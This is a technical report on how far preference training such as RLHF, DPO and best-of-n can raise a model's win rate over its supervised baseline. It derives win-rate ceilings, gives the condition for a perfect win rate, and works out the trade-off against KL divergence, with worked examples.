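# How much training on pairwise human preferences can improve on supervised fine-tuning, and when a model can win every comparison

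## What does it mean for a model to win against its supervised baseline?

Developers usually teach a language model to answer questions in two stages. They first train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in preference training, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and the developers train the model further on those picks. To measure what the second stage added, developers have people compare the new model's answers with the supervised model's. The new model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer. A model that only matches the supervised one gets 50%, and the highest possible win rate may be below 100% because people's choices are partly random.

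Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training after pre-training (the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text) into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert sees preference fine-tuning as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Developers ask people for their preferences because these qualities have no correct answer to check against.

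### From example answers to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical. They started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by about 40 contractors. This fine-tuning works the same way as pre-training but uses better material. At each point in an example answer, training raises the probability of the word that comes next.

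Supervised fine-tuning produces the supervised baseline, which can be treated as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π_ref(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Sampling twice from the same prompt usually gives two different responses, which can then be compared as a pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup, in which a rater sees two responses to each prompt, both drawn from the supervised baseline, and the rater's preference is recorded. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by having a labeller rank four to nine responses at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

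Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then trains the policy to score well. Fitting the scores takes some assumption about how they turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a numerical reward r(x, y) and

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

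The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y' on prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding a hundred to every reward for a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under it. To do this, they minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the other one.

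With the reward model in hand, reinforcement learning starts from the supervised baseline and looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E stands for the average over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π. The subtracted term is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the baseline's. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, write the divergence out as a sum, which for a single prompt is

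KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Suppose the baseline produces a certain response one time in a thousand and the new policy always produces it. The divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. It is infinite when the new policy gives any probability to a response outside the baseline's support, the set of responses with positive probability under the baseline.

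Why penalise movement at all, if movement is the point of training? Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons. The reward model is accurate only around the kind of response it has seen, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The weight β sets the price of moving. For any given reward the best policy has a known form,

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

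so ideal training takes the baseline's own probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, gently if β is large and steeply if it is small.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this formula to express the reward as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can then substitute this expression into the reward model's loss to train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

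### The win rate, and why it starts at 0.5

Defining the win rate requires only the preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x), not the Bradley-Terry assumption about people. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) interprets this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y' given x. The paper requires P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) to add up to 1, so the rater has to pick one. Preferences on a pair are deterministic if the preference probability is 0 or 1, and stochastic if it lies between.

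The win rate of a policy π against an opponent π' is the average preference probability,

P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)],

over prompts x, responses y drawn from π and responses y' drawn from π'. A lot can hide in such an average. A win rate of 0.75 fits a model whose answers three raters in four prefer on every prompt. It fits equally well a model whose answers everybody prefers on half of the prompts and that is no different from its opponent on the other half.

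A policy's win rate against itself is always 0.5, whatever people's preferences are and however much better some of its responses are than others. If we draw two responses independently from the policy, one for each side, the draw (y, y') is exactly as likely as its mirror image (y', y). The first contributes P(y ≻ y' | x) to the win rate and the second contributes P(y' ≻ y | x). These add up to 1, so they average 0.5. Every draw has such a mirror image, so the average over all draws is also 0.5. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the same fact in matrix form. If P is the table of preference probabilities, the win rate of π₁ against π₂ is π₁ᵀPπ₂, where P plus its transpose has a 1 in every cell.

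Evaluators estimate a preference probability from votes. They draw one response from each model and ask a rater which is better, and a model's share of the votes approaches its win rate as votes accumulate. Ouyang and colleagues used their supervised model with 175 billion parameters as the common opponent, because its performance was near the middle of the models they wanted to compare. InstructGPT, their name for the models that had gone through all the stages, won 73.4% of comparisons against it, give or take 2 points. Against the original GPT-3, which had not been trained on example answers, the largest InstructGPT model won 85%. A win rate is therefore meaningful only when the opponent is named.

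A win also depends on who the raters are. "The population" in the definition is whatever population the evaluator draws raters from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values at large.

### Why the same comparison can go either way

A preference probability of 0.7 can describe quite different situations, and it helps to distinguish them before using the number in calculations.

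A single rater might not give the same answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research. In a classic 1964 study, people who heard the same political question again months later gave answers close to random. People often have no existing preference to report, so they form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the same annotators' labels drift over time.

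Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They worry about votes that reflect no preference at all, and about votes that follow the order of presentation or the wording. The second kind is biased in a particular direction, so averaging does not remove the error. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. However, these annotators were rating contested, value-laden material, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are probably much more consistent.

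Another possibility is that each rater always gives the same answer, but different raters give different answers. Munos and colleagues make a related point with a hypothetical population in which one third always prefers response y₂ to response y₁ and the other two thirds are indifferent. The population's preference probability for y₂ over y₁ is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 2/3, which is not the preference probability of any single person in it. Data on how much real raters disagree comes later.

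The request itself may also leave open what the person wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two users who type the same words, where a detailed answer suits one and seems too long to the other. A rater who sees only those words has to guess. OpenAI's labellers were in this position because they were mostly judging answers to other people's prompts. Their instructions were to infer the intention as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The rating criterion can be just as open. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each may apply their own interpretation with complete consistency.

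The preference probability combines all of this into one number. The breakdown doesn't affect the win rate, since only the total enters the formula, but it matters to anyone who hopes to change the total. A clarifying question can settle what a user wants, and a model that knows its user can adapt to that user's taste, but neither helps with a rater who would have voted the other way at another time.

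### Why this yardstick and not another

Win rate is the customary measure. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes win rate judged by humans as the gold standard, but notes that it is expensive and that the size and make-up of the worker pool can bias it. The obvious argument for using win rate is that, like the data, it is based on comparisons. A win rate of 0.6 also means the same thing whatever units the rewards are in, while the average score from a reward model has no natural zero, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no observable effect.

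Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a stronger claim. They start from the process that generates preference data, in which a prompt, a pair of responses and a label each come from a probability distribution, and ask which evaluations of a model respect that process. They impose two requirements:

- *Consistency with preferences.* The evaluation has to rank responses as the preference probabilities rank them.
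- *Consistency with prevalence.* Responses have to count in proportion to how often they occur.

Some familiar measures fail even these weak-sounding requirements. The probability that a model gives to a set of reference answers reflects how common those answers are, but not which of them people prefer. Ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability, fails in the opposite way because it ignores how likely the model is to produce either response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses it to study how training works, and explicitly not as a measure of quality. A model would have perfect ranking accuracy on a pair if it gave the preferred response a probability of two in a billion and the other response one in a billion, even if it gave nearly all the remaining probability to a third response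 that everybody hates.

Zhang and Ranganath show (Proposition 3.3) that only a win rate meets both requirements, where "a win rate" means the average of h(P(y ≻ y' | x)) for some increasing function h. The ordinary win rate is the case where h is the identity. The argument starts with policies that always give a single response. For these, an evaluation reduces to one number per pair of responses, and consistency with preferences requires that number to increase with the preference probability. Any other policy is a mixture of such policies, and weighting by prevalence makes its score the corresponding weighted average.

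The proof assumes that the set of responses is discrete, which is true of text. It also assumes that the evaluation is a linear average over responses, and the result depends mostly on this second assumption. Someone who cares about the worst answer in ten thousand, or about variety among a model's answers to one prompt, needs a measure that is not an average of this kind, and the proposition is no reason to abandon it. Someone also has to choose the opponent that the model is compared against. The supervised baseline is a sensible choice for measuring what preference training added, but that choice does not follow from the mathematics.

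The choice of h can also change which model scores higher. If h is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and Bradley-Terry holds, the score is the model's average reward minus the opponent's, so average reward belongs to the same family as the win rate. Suppose the opponent always gives the same response. Model A's responses each beat it with probability 0.70. Half of model B's responses beat it with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.40. Model A has the higher win rate, 0.70 against 0.695. But model B has the higher average reward, leading the opponent by 2.1 points against A's 0.85, because log-odds keep growing as a probability nears 1, while the probability itself can barely increase. Munos and colleagues likewise warn that maximising reward can differ from maximising the chance of winning, even where Bradley-Terry fits perfectly.

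The plain preference probability is still the version evaluators report, and its meaning is obvious. Measured this way against the supervised baseline, every model starts preference training at exactly 0.5. How far above 0.5 can any amount of training take it?

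## How high can the win rate go, and when can it reach one?

A win rate is an average over many comparisons, and its limit becomes visible if we do the averaging in two steps. Take a prompt x and one candidate response y, and first average over everything the supervised baseline might say. The result is the average preference score of y, the probability that a rater prefers y to a random response of the baseline:

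s(x, y) = Σ_y' π_ref(y' | x) · P(y ≻ y' | x).

A score of 0.7 means that y would win 70% of its comparisons against fresh draws from the baseline. The second step averages these scores over the responses that the policy gives, and then over prompts:

P(π ≻ π_ref) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y | x) · s(x, y) ].

This is the same win rate as before, with the sums reordered to separate the part that training can change from the part that it can't. Training changes π(y | x), which is how often the model gives each response, but not the scores, which depend only on the raters and the baseline.

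Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this identity for a judge who always picks the response with the higher reward and counts a tie as half a win. A response's score is then the share of the baseline's output with a lower reward, plus half the share with an equal reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling every reward would not change any response's score or any policy's win rate.

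### The ceiling

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. On any prompt, then, no policy beats the baseline more often than a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response, and

win-rate ceiling = E_x[ max_y s(x, y) ].

A policy that gives a top-scoring response on every prompt reaches the ceiling. Against a fixed opponent, randomising between responses can't do better, and it does equally well only when those responses tie for the top score.

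This formula, the condition for a win rate of one and the numerical examples below (except those with a cited source) are original to this report, though each takes only a few lines of algebra. The closest published quantity is the duality gap, which Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) use in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* to measure how far a policy is from one that no opponent beats. For a given policy and prompt, the gap is the highest win rate any opponent has against the policy, minus the policy's own win rate against its strongest opponent. Both terms involve the same opponent, so the two win rates add up to 1 and the gap is twice the opponent's win rate, minus 1. When the policy is the baseline, its strongest opponent's win rate is the ceiling, so the ceiling on that prompt is (1 + gap) / 2. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) has the corresponding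 relation with a KL penalty subtracted from the win rate. Hosseini and colleagues also use a single response as the strongest reply to a fixed policy in their proofs, for the reason given above.

The raters' preferences, the baseline and the set of responses the policy may give determine the ceiling on the win rate. While these stay fixed, more preference data, more compute or a better algorithm can bring a policy closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. More data only improves the estimate of which response scores highest.

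A measured win rate can still exceed the ceiling by chance. If a policy's true win rate is 71% and an evaluator collects 100 independent votes, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a result of 75% would not be surprising.

The ceiling also can't fall below 0.5. On each prompt, the baseline's responses score 0.5 on average against the baseline itself, so at least one of them must score 0.5 or more.

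### A worked example

Suppose there is one prompt, and the baseline answers it with A half the time, with B 30% of the time and with C 20% of the time. Raters prefer C to A with probability 0.8, C to B with probability 0.7, and B to A with probability 0.6. The score of C is

s(C) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.71.

The last term covers the cases where the baseline also answers C. A rater who has to choose between two identical answers picks each with probability 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.41 for A and 0.51 for B. The table compares these scores with those we would get if every rater agreed with the majority on each pair.

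| Response | Baseline probability | Score with the preferences above | Score if C always beats B and A, and B always beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

With the original preferences, the highest possible win rate is 0.71, which a policy reaches by always giving C. A policy that gives C 80% of the time and B otherwise has a win rate of 0.67. Although a majority prefers C to each of the other answers, the policy that always gives C still loses 29% of its comparisons. Ten of those 29 percentage points come from raters who prefer A to C, nine from raters who prefer B to C, and ten from comparisons of C with itself.

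If the preferences become deterministic, the first two losses disappear and the third remains, so the ceiling rises to 0.90. An evaluator would get close to this ceiling with the same people and answers by asking a large panel about each pair and recording only the majority verdict.

The scores in any such table must average 0.5 when weighted by the baseline's probabilities, which provides a quick check. Here, 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.5. Beirami and colleagues have a similar example, in which the baseline gives three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. They print the scores as 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which have a weighted average of 0.635. Their formula gives 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, which average 0.5, so the first two printed scores appear to be mistakes. The top score is correct, so the ceiling in their example is still 0.95.

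The A, B, C example doesn't satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 3 to 2 for B over A and 7 to 3 for C over B would imply 7 to 2 for C over A. That is a probability of 0.78, but the example uses 0.80. This doesn't affect the ceiling, because its derivation doesn't use rewards.

The average preference score also turns up in a training objective. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that RLHF replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each single response. Their alternative, identity policy optimisation, maximises the probability of winning against a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution, which becomes the following when the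 fixed policy is the baseline:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y) / τ).

With τ = 0.1 in the example, the best policy gives C about 75% of the time and has a win rate of 0.65. As τ shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on C and the win rate rises towards 0.71. For any positive τ, even a perfect optimiser of this objective stays below the ceiling, unless all the baseline's responses have the same score.

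### Changing what the ceiling depends on

Suppose the model can also give a new response D, which the baseline never gives and which every rater prefers to A, B and C. Then D scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, and the ceiling is 1. This holds even if raters disagree about A, B and C as much as before, because when a policy always answers D, every comparison is between D and one of those three. If raters preferred D to each of the others with probability 0.9, D would score 0.9.

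The example shows that the ceiling can depend on which responses are allowed. The identity policy optimisation formula multiplies the baseline's probabilities, so a response with probability zero under the baseline keeps probability zero. The ceiling for such a method is the highest score among responses the baseline can produce, which is 0.71 here even if D exists. The ceiling over all responses is at least as high.

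The ceiling also depends on the baseline. If the baseline always answered A, a policy that always answered C would win 80% of the time. If the baseline were instead a supervised fine-tuned model that answered C with probability 0.8 and A and B with probability 0.1 each, the same policy would win only 55% of the time, even though its users would get the same answer. Two laboratories that each report a win rate over their own supervised model could therefore have different ceilings even with identical raters and prompts, and the one with the better supervised model would often have the lower ceiling.

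The highest possible win rate also depends on the information the policy has. Suppose half of users always prefer a long answer, the other half always prefer a short one, and the baseline gives long and short answers equally often. If the policy's only input is the text of the request, long and short answers both have a win rate of 0.5, so no policy can improve on the baseline. If the input also includes which length the user prefers, the policy can always give an answer of that length. It then wins every comparison with an answer of the other length and half of those with an answer of the same length, so its win rate is 0.75, the highest possible in this case.

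In the formula, knowing the user makes x more detailed. The policy can then pick the best response for each kind of user, which is never worse than picking one response for all of them.

### The condition for a win rate of exactly one

A policy's win rate over the baseline is one if and only if, on almost every prompt, it gives only responses that raters always prefer to almost all of the baseline's responses.

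"Almost" here means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero. For text, the condition is simpler within a single prompt, because any response either has positive probability or never occurs. Every response the policy can give must be preferred with probability 1 to every response the baseline can give.

To prove this, look at the losses. The policy's loss rate is

1 − P(π ≻ π_ref) = E[1 − P(y ≻ y' | x)],

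where the average runs over prompts, over the policy's responses y and over the baseline's responses y'. The quantity inside the average is never negative. If the condition holds, it is zero on every draw apart from exceptions of total probability zero, so the loss rate is zero and the win rate is one.

If the condition fails, then with some positive probability p, the draw is one where the chance of losing is at least some positive number ε. Those draws contribute at least p × ε to the loss rate, so the win rate is less than one.

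The condition applies only to pairs with one response from each side, as the example with D showed, but it is strict for those pairs. If the policy merely matches the baseline on one prompt that makes up 1% of the traffic, the win rate can be at most 0.995.

### Answers that the baseline already gives

Suppose the baseline gives the response y with probability q. Against its own copies y wins half the time, and against everything else it wins at most always, so

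s(x, y) ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2.

The simplest case is an example from Beirami and colleagues with two equally likely responses, one of which always beats the other. The better response has q = 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.75. They consider best-of-n, a policy that draws n responses from the baseline and returns the one with the highest reward. It returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The win rate is 0.625 with two draws and about 0.72 with four, and it stays below 0.75 for any number of draws.

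A policy with a win rate of exactly one therefore can't share any response with the baseline, because a shared response would sometimes be compared with itself and lose half of those comparisons. A policy that gives responses outside the baseline's support has infinite KL divergence from it, which means no policy with a finite KL divergence from the baseline on every prompt can have a win rate of one. So the KL penalty in ordinary preference training rules out a perfect win rate, whatever the raters prefer.

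The bound also holds when equally good responses are worded differently. If raters are indifferent between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wins half of the comparisons with the other. In this case, q is the total probability of all the versions that raters consider equally good.

On factual questions, the highest possible win rate depends on how often the baseline is already right. Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model on "What is the capital of France?" as an example of a prompt whose responses vary little. If a baseline answers it correctly 98% of the time and raters don't care about the wording, a further-trained model can do no better than answer correctly every time. It then ties 98% of comparisons and wins the other 2%, which gives a win rate of 0.51 when a tie counts as half a win. If the baseline solves a hard mathematics problem only 5% of the time, a model that always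 solves it has a win rate of 0.975, provided that raters can always recognise the correct solution and don't mind how the model presents it.

The overall ceiling is an average over prompts, so easy questions lower it in proportion to their share. If the ceiling is 0.5 on a share f of the prompts, the overall ceiling is at most 1 − f/2. When 30% of prompts are like this, no model can win more than 85% of comparisons, even if everybody prefers its answers to all the other prompts. A test set of difficult prompts allows a higher win rate than one that reflects ordinary use, if ordinary use includes many questions that the baseline already answers well.

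### Certainty and finite rewards

The Bradley-Terry model also keeps the win rate below 1 when rewards are finite, because it computes the probability that one response beats another by applying the logistic function to the difference in their rewards. This probability approaches 1 as the difference grows but never reaches it.

| Reward lead of y over y' | P(y ≻ y' \| x) | Comparisons lost per 100 |
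|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |

Raising the win probability from 0.73 to 0.88 takes one more point of reward, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 1.6. Beyond that, each tenfold cut in the share of comparisons lost takes about 2.3 more points, so a win probability of 0.999 needs a lead of 6.9 points.

The table applies to a lead over one response. A model needs a lead over the full range of the baseline's responses, and its average lead can overstate its win rate. Suppose half of the baseline's answers are as good as y, and y leads the other half by six points. The average lead is three points, which would give a win rate of 0.95 if the lead were the same over every answer. But y's actual win rate is the average of 0.50 and 0.998, or about 0.75. A large lead over bad answers can't make up for a small lead over good ones, because y already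 wins almost every comparison with the bad answers and has little room to improve there.

Unanimous votes don't show that a preference is certain. If 100 raters all prefer y to y', the preference probability may still be 0.97, since a run of 100 votes for y would then occur about one time in 20. Preference datasets commonly have one vote per pair, which makes unanimity automatic and very weak evidence of certainty. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes what happens if training wrongly treats such votes as certainty. Bradley-Terry then requires an infinite difference in reward between the two responses. In direct preference optimisation, the fitted policy gives the losing response no probability relative to the winning one, however large the weight on the KL penalty. The policy's true win rate against the baseline still depends on the real preference probabilities.

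### Preferences that go round in a circle

A perfect win rate against a fixed opponent doesn't require transitive preferences, and the proof above never used transitivity. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. Group preferences often aren't transitive, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that this can happen even when each member's preferences are.

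The game of rock, paper, scissors makes this easy to see. If the baseline always plays rock, a policy that always plays paper has a win rate of one. Scissors would beat that policy every time, but the baseline never plays scissors, so the loss to scissors has no effect on this win rate. (It matters a great deal for a model that has to face other opponents.)

The game also shows that deterministic preferences don't guarantee a high ceiling. Suppose the baseline plays the three moves equally often. Each move then beats one third of the baseline's moves, loses to another third and ties with the rest, so every move scores 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.5. If the baseline instead plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the ceiling is paper's score of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. A high ceiling requires a response that beats nearly everything the baseline produces, and such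 a response may not exist even if raters agree on every pair.

### Approaching one without reaching it

A win rate of exactly one is impossible for most real language models. A standard model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability at each step, so the baseline can produce any text up to its length limit unless the developers cut off unlikely tokens when sampling. Every possible response therefore has some probability q above zero under the baseline and scores at most 1 − q/2.

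For long, open-ended answers, exact overlap with the baseline hardly lowers the win rate. If a response has 200 tokens and the baseline gives each of them a probability of one half, q is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and no evaluation could detect the loss. The baseline can still lower the win rate by producing equally good versions of the answer. For short factual answers, q can be close to 1, and overlap may account for almost the whole shortfall from a win rate of one.

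Beirami and colleagues show how a policy's win rate can approach one when the judge is deterministic and each response is improbable. If we draw n + 1 responses from the baseline and assign n to the best-of-n policy and one to its opponent, each is equally likely to be the best. Without ties, the policy therefore wins with probability n / (n + 1), which is 0.80 for n = 4, 0.91 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 99. Ties can only lower this probability, so n / (n + 1) is an upper bound in general. As n grows, the win rate tends to the ceiling of 1 − q/2, where q is the baseline's probability of giving the best response.

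They also analyse a policy that keeps drawing from the baseline until a response reaches a set reward. If the baseline reaches that reward with probability w, the policy beats every baseline response below that reward and half of those at or above it, so its win rate is 1 − w/2. Choosing from the top 10% of the baseline's responses gives 0.95, and choosing from the top 1% gives 0.995. Both policies use only responses that the baseline could produce, but their win rates assume a judge who always agrees with the ranking. If human raters sometimes pick the lower-ranked response, the win rate would level off at a lower value as the policies draw more responses.

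The ceiling can even be one without any policy reaching it. This happens if the baseline has an endless list of responses, giving the first half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time and so on, and each response always beats all the earlier ones. The fifth response then scores 0.953 and the tenth scores 0.9985. Later responses score as close to one as we like, but each has a better one after it, so there is no best policy. The maximum in the ceiling formula must then be replaced by a supremum, the smallest number that no score exceeds. A real model has a finite vocabulary and a length limit, so it has finitely many possible responses and the maximum exists.

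If a model's win rate is near one, few of its comparisons can be contested, where a contested comparison is one in which at least 20% of raters would prefer the baseline's response. The model loses each contested comparison with probability at least 0.2, so at most 25% of comparisons can be contested if its win rate is 0.95, and at most 5% if its win rate is 0.99. Conversely, if half of all comparisons would be contested whatever the new model answers, its win rate can't exceed 0.90.

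## How far must a model move from the baseline to win more often?

The win-rate ceiling does not account for how rarely the baseline gives the top-scoring response. Preference training includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model makes rare responses common. Capping the KL divergence from the baseline at K nats therefore puts a second limit on the win rate, even when raters always agree. Best-of-n shows this limit most clearly, because its win rate and KL divergence both have simple formulas.

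### What best-of-n gains and what it costs

Suppose that preferences are deterministic and transitive, and that the baseline almost never gives the same response twice. Each response then has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the baseline's output that it beats. This rank is also the response's average preference score. A response drawn from the baseline is equally likely to have any rank.

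Best-of-n keeps the highest-ranked of n draws. All n draws fall below rank u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes a response of rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. This factor is n at the very top and close to zero near the bottom. The average rank of the response it returns is n/(n + 1), which is the win rate that the last section found by counting draws. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor,

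KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the highest of n ranks.

Could some other policy win more often at the same KL divergence? Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, solve for the best one. It multiplies the baseline's probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c means a larger budget. Its win rate and divergence are

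win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of this optimum, and that the gap is largest at n = 2. The last column below comes from solving their formulas numerically.

| n | Win rate of best-of-n | KL divergence (nats) | Best win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.676 |
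| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.985 |

The first 0.19 nats buy almost 17 percentage points. Going from 16 draws to 64 costs another 1.34 nats and buys about four.

When c is large, the win rate is close to 1 − 1/c and the KL divergence K is close to log c − 1, so the loss rate is about e^(−(K+1)). At n = 64, K is 3.17, and e^(−4.17) is 0.0154, which matches the loss rate of 1/65. Each tenfold cut in the loss rate requires about 2.3 more nats. Reaching a win rate of 0.90 takes about 1.3 nats, 0.95 takes 2.0 and 0.99 takes 3.6.

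For smaller K, e^(−(K+1)) is still a lower bound on the shortfall δ, which is the policy's average distance from the top rank. Among all distributions on the positive numbers with average δ, the exponential distribution has the highest entropy (a measure of spread), which is 1 + log δ. The ranks under the baseline are uniform, so a policy's KL divergence is at least minus the entropy of its ranks. K must therefore be at least −1 − log δ, which rearranges to δ ≥ e^(−(K+1)).

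### When the baseline has only a few responses

Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, though many papers had stated it as an exact equality. Their counterexample is the baseline with two equally likely responses from the last section, where best-of-n can't exceed a win rate of 0.75. Its KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, because always giving the better response only doubles that response's probability, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

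In general, if the baseline gives its best response with probability q, the divergence of best-of-n can exceed log(1/q) only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The KL formula becomes inaccurate once n is large compared with 1/q, because extra draws then mostly repeat a response that best-of-n has already found. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues bound the error in the KL formula by 2n(n − 1)δ and the error in the win-rate formula by (n − 1)δ/2. With n = 64 and δ = one in a million, these bounds are 0.008 nats and 0.003 percentage points. The formulas are therefore safe for long answers, but the KL formula was already loose at about 20 draws for "What is the capital of France?"

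Because of this error, published charts that use the formula place best-of-n too far from the baseline and make its trade-off look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose using the baseline's probability of the response that best-of-n returns, which evaluators can compute, to estimate the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the upper bound under weaker conditions, which allow several responses to share a reward.

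### Random preferences never improve the trade-off

The argument so far assumed that raters always agree on which response is better. If their choices are partly random, a model must still move at least as far from the baseline to reach a high win rate, because there is a limit on how well any group of responses can score.

Take any set of responses that the baseline gives with total probability a. Draw two responses from the baseline and count the cases in which the first comes from the set and wins. The second response lies outside the set with probability 1 − a, and the first can then win at most every time. With probability a the second response also comes from the set, and by symmetry the first wins exactly half of those comparisons. The set's contribution to the baseline's average score is therefore at most

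a(1 − a) + a²/2 = a − a²/2.

If preferences are deterministic and transitive and no response repeats, the top-ranked fraction a of responses reaches this limit, because its scores range from 1 − a to 1 and average 1 − a/2. In the A, B, C example, C has a baseline probability of 0.2, so it can contribute at most 0.18. It contributes 0.142 with the stochastic preferences and 0.18 if raters always follow the majority.

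To extend this from sets to policies, we describe a policy by the factor g = π/π_ref by which it multiplies each response's probability. Its KL divergence is the average of g · log g under the baseline, which depends only on how the factors are distributed, not on which responses receive them. We can therefore take any policy under stochastic preferences and assign the same factors to responses in an ideal ranking, with the largest factors at the top, without changing the KL divergence.

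The win rate can't fall. Each threshold t defines a set of responses, those with a factor above t. The policy's win rate is the integral of these sets' contributions over all thresholds, and the ideal ranking makes every contribution as large as possible. Deterministic and transitive preferences are therefore the most favourable case, and the last column of the table above is an upper limit for any raters and any baseline. The limit also holds for KL divergence averaged over prompts. Each extra nat adds less to the win rate than the one before, so dividing the divergence unevenly among prompts can't raise the average win rate above the curve.

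Beirami and colleagues make the slightly stronger conjecture that best-of-n with a deterministic judge never lies above the curve traced by n/(n + 1) and log n − (n − 1)/n. The set argument allows it to exceed that curve by up to about 0.9 percentage points, so the conjecture remains unproved.

### A limit on how much any response gains

A budget can also cap the factor itself. Suppose that a policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the baseline does. Its win rate is then at most

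1 − 1/(2M).

Since π is never more than M times π_ref, we can write the baseline as a mixture that samples from π with probability 1/M and from some other policy the rest of the time. The policy π wins half of its comparisons with itself and at most all of the others, so its win rate is at most 1/(2M) + (1 − 1/M), which is the formula above. The proof doesn't require transitivity, rewards or agreement between raters. A policy that at most doubles any response's probability can win at most 75% of the time, and one that raises it at most tenfold can win at most 95%.

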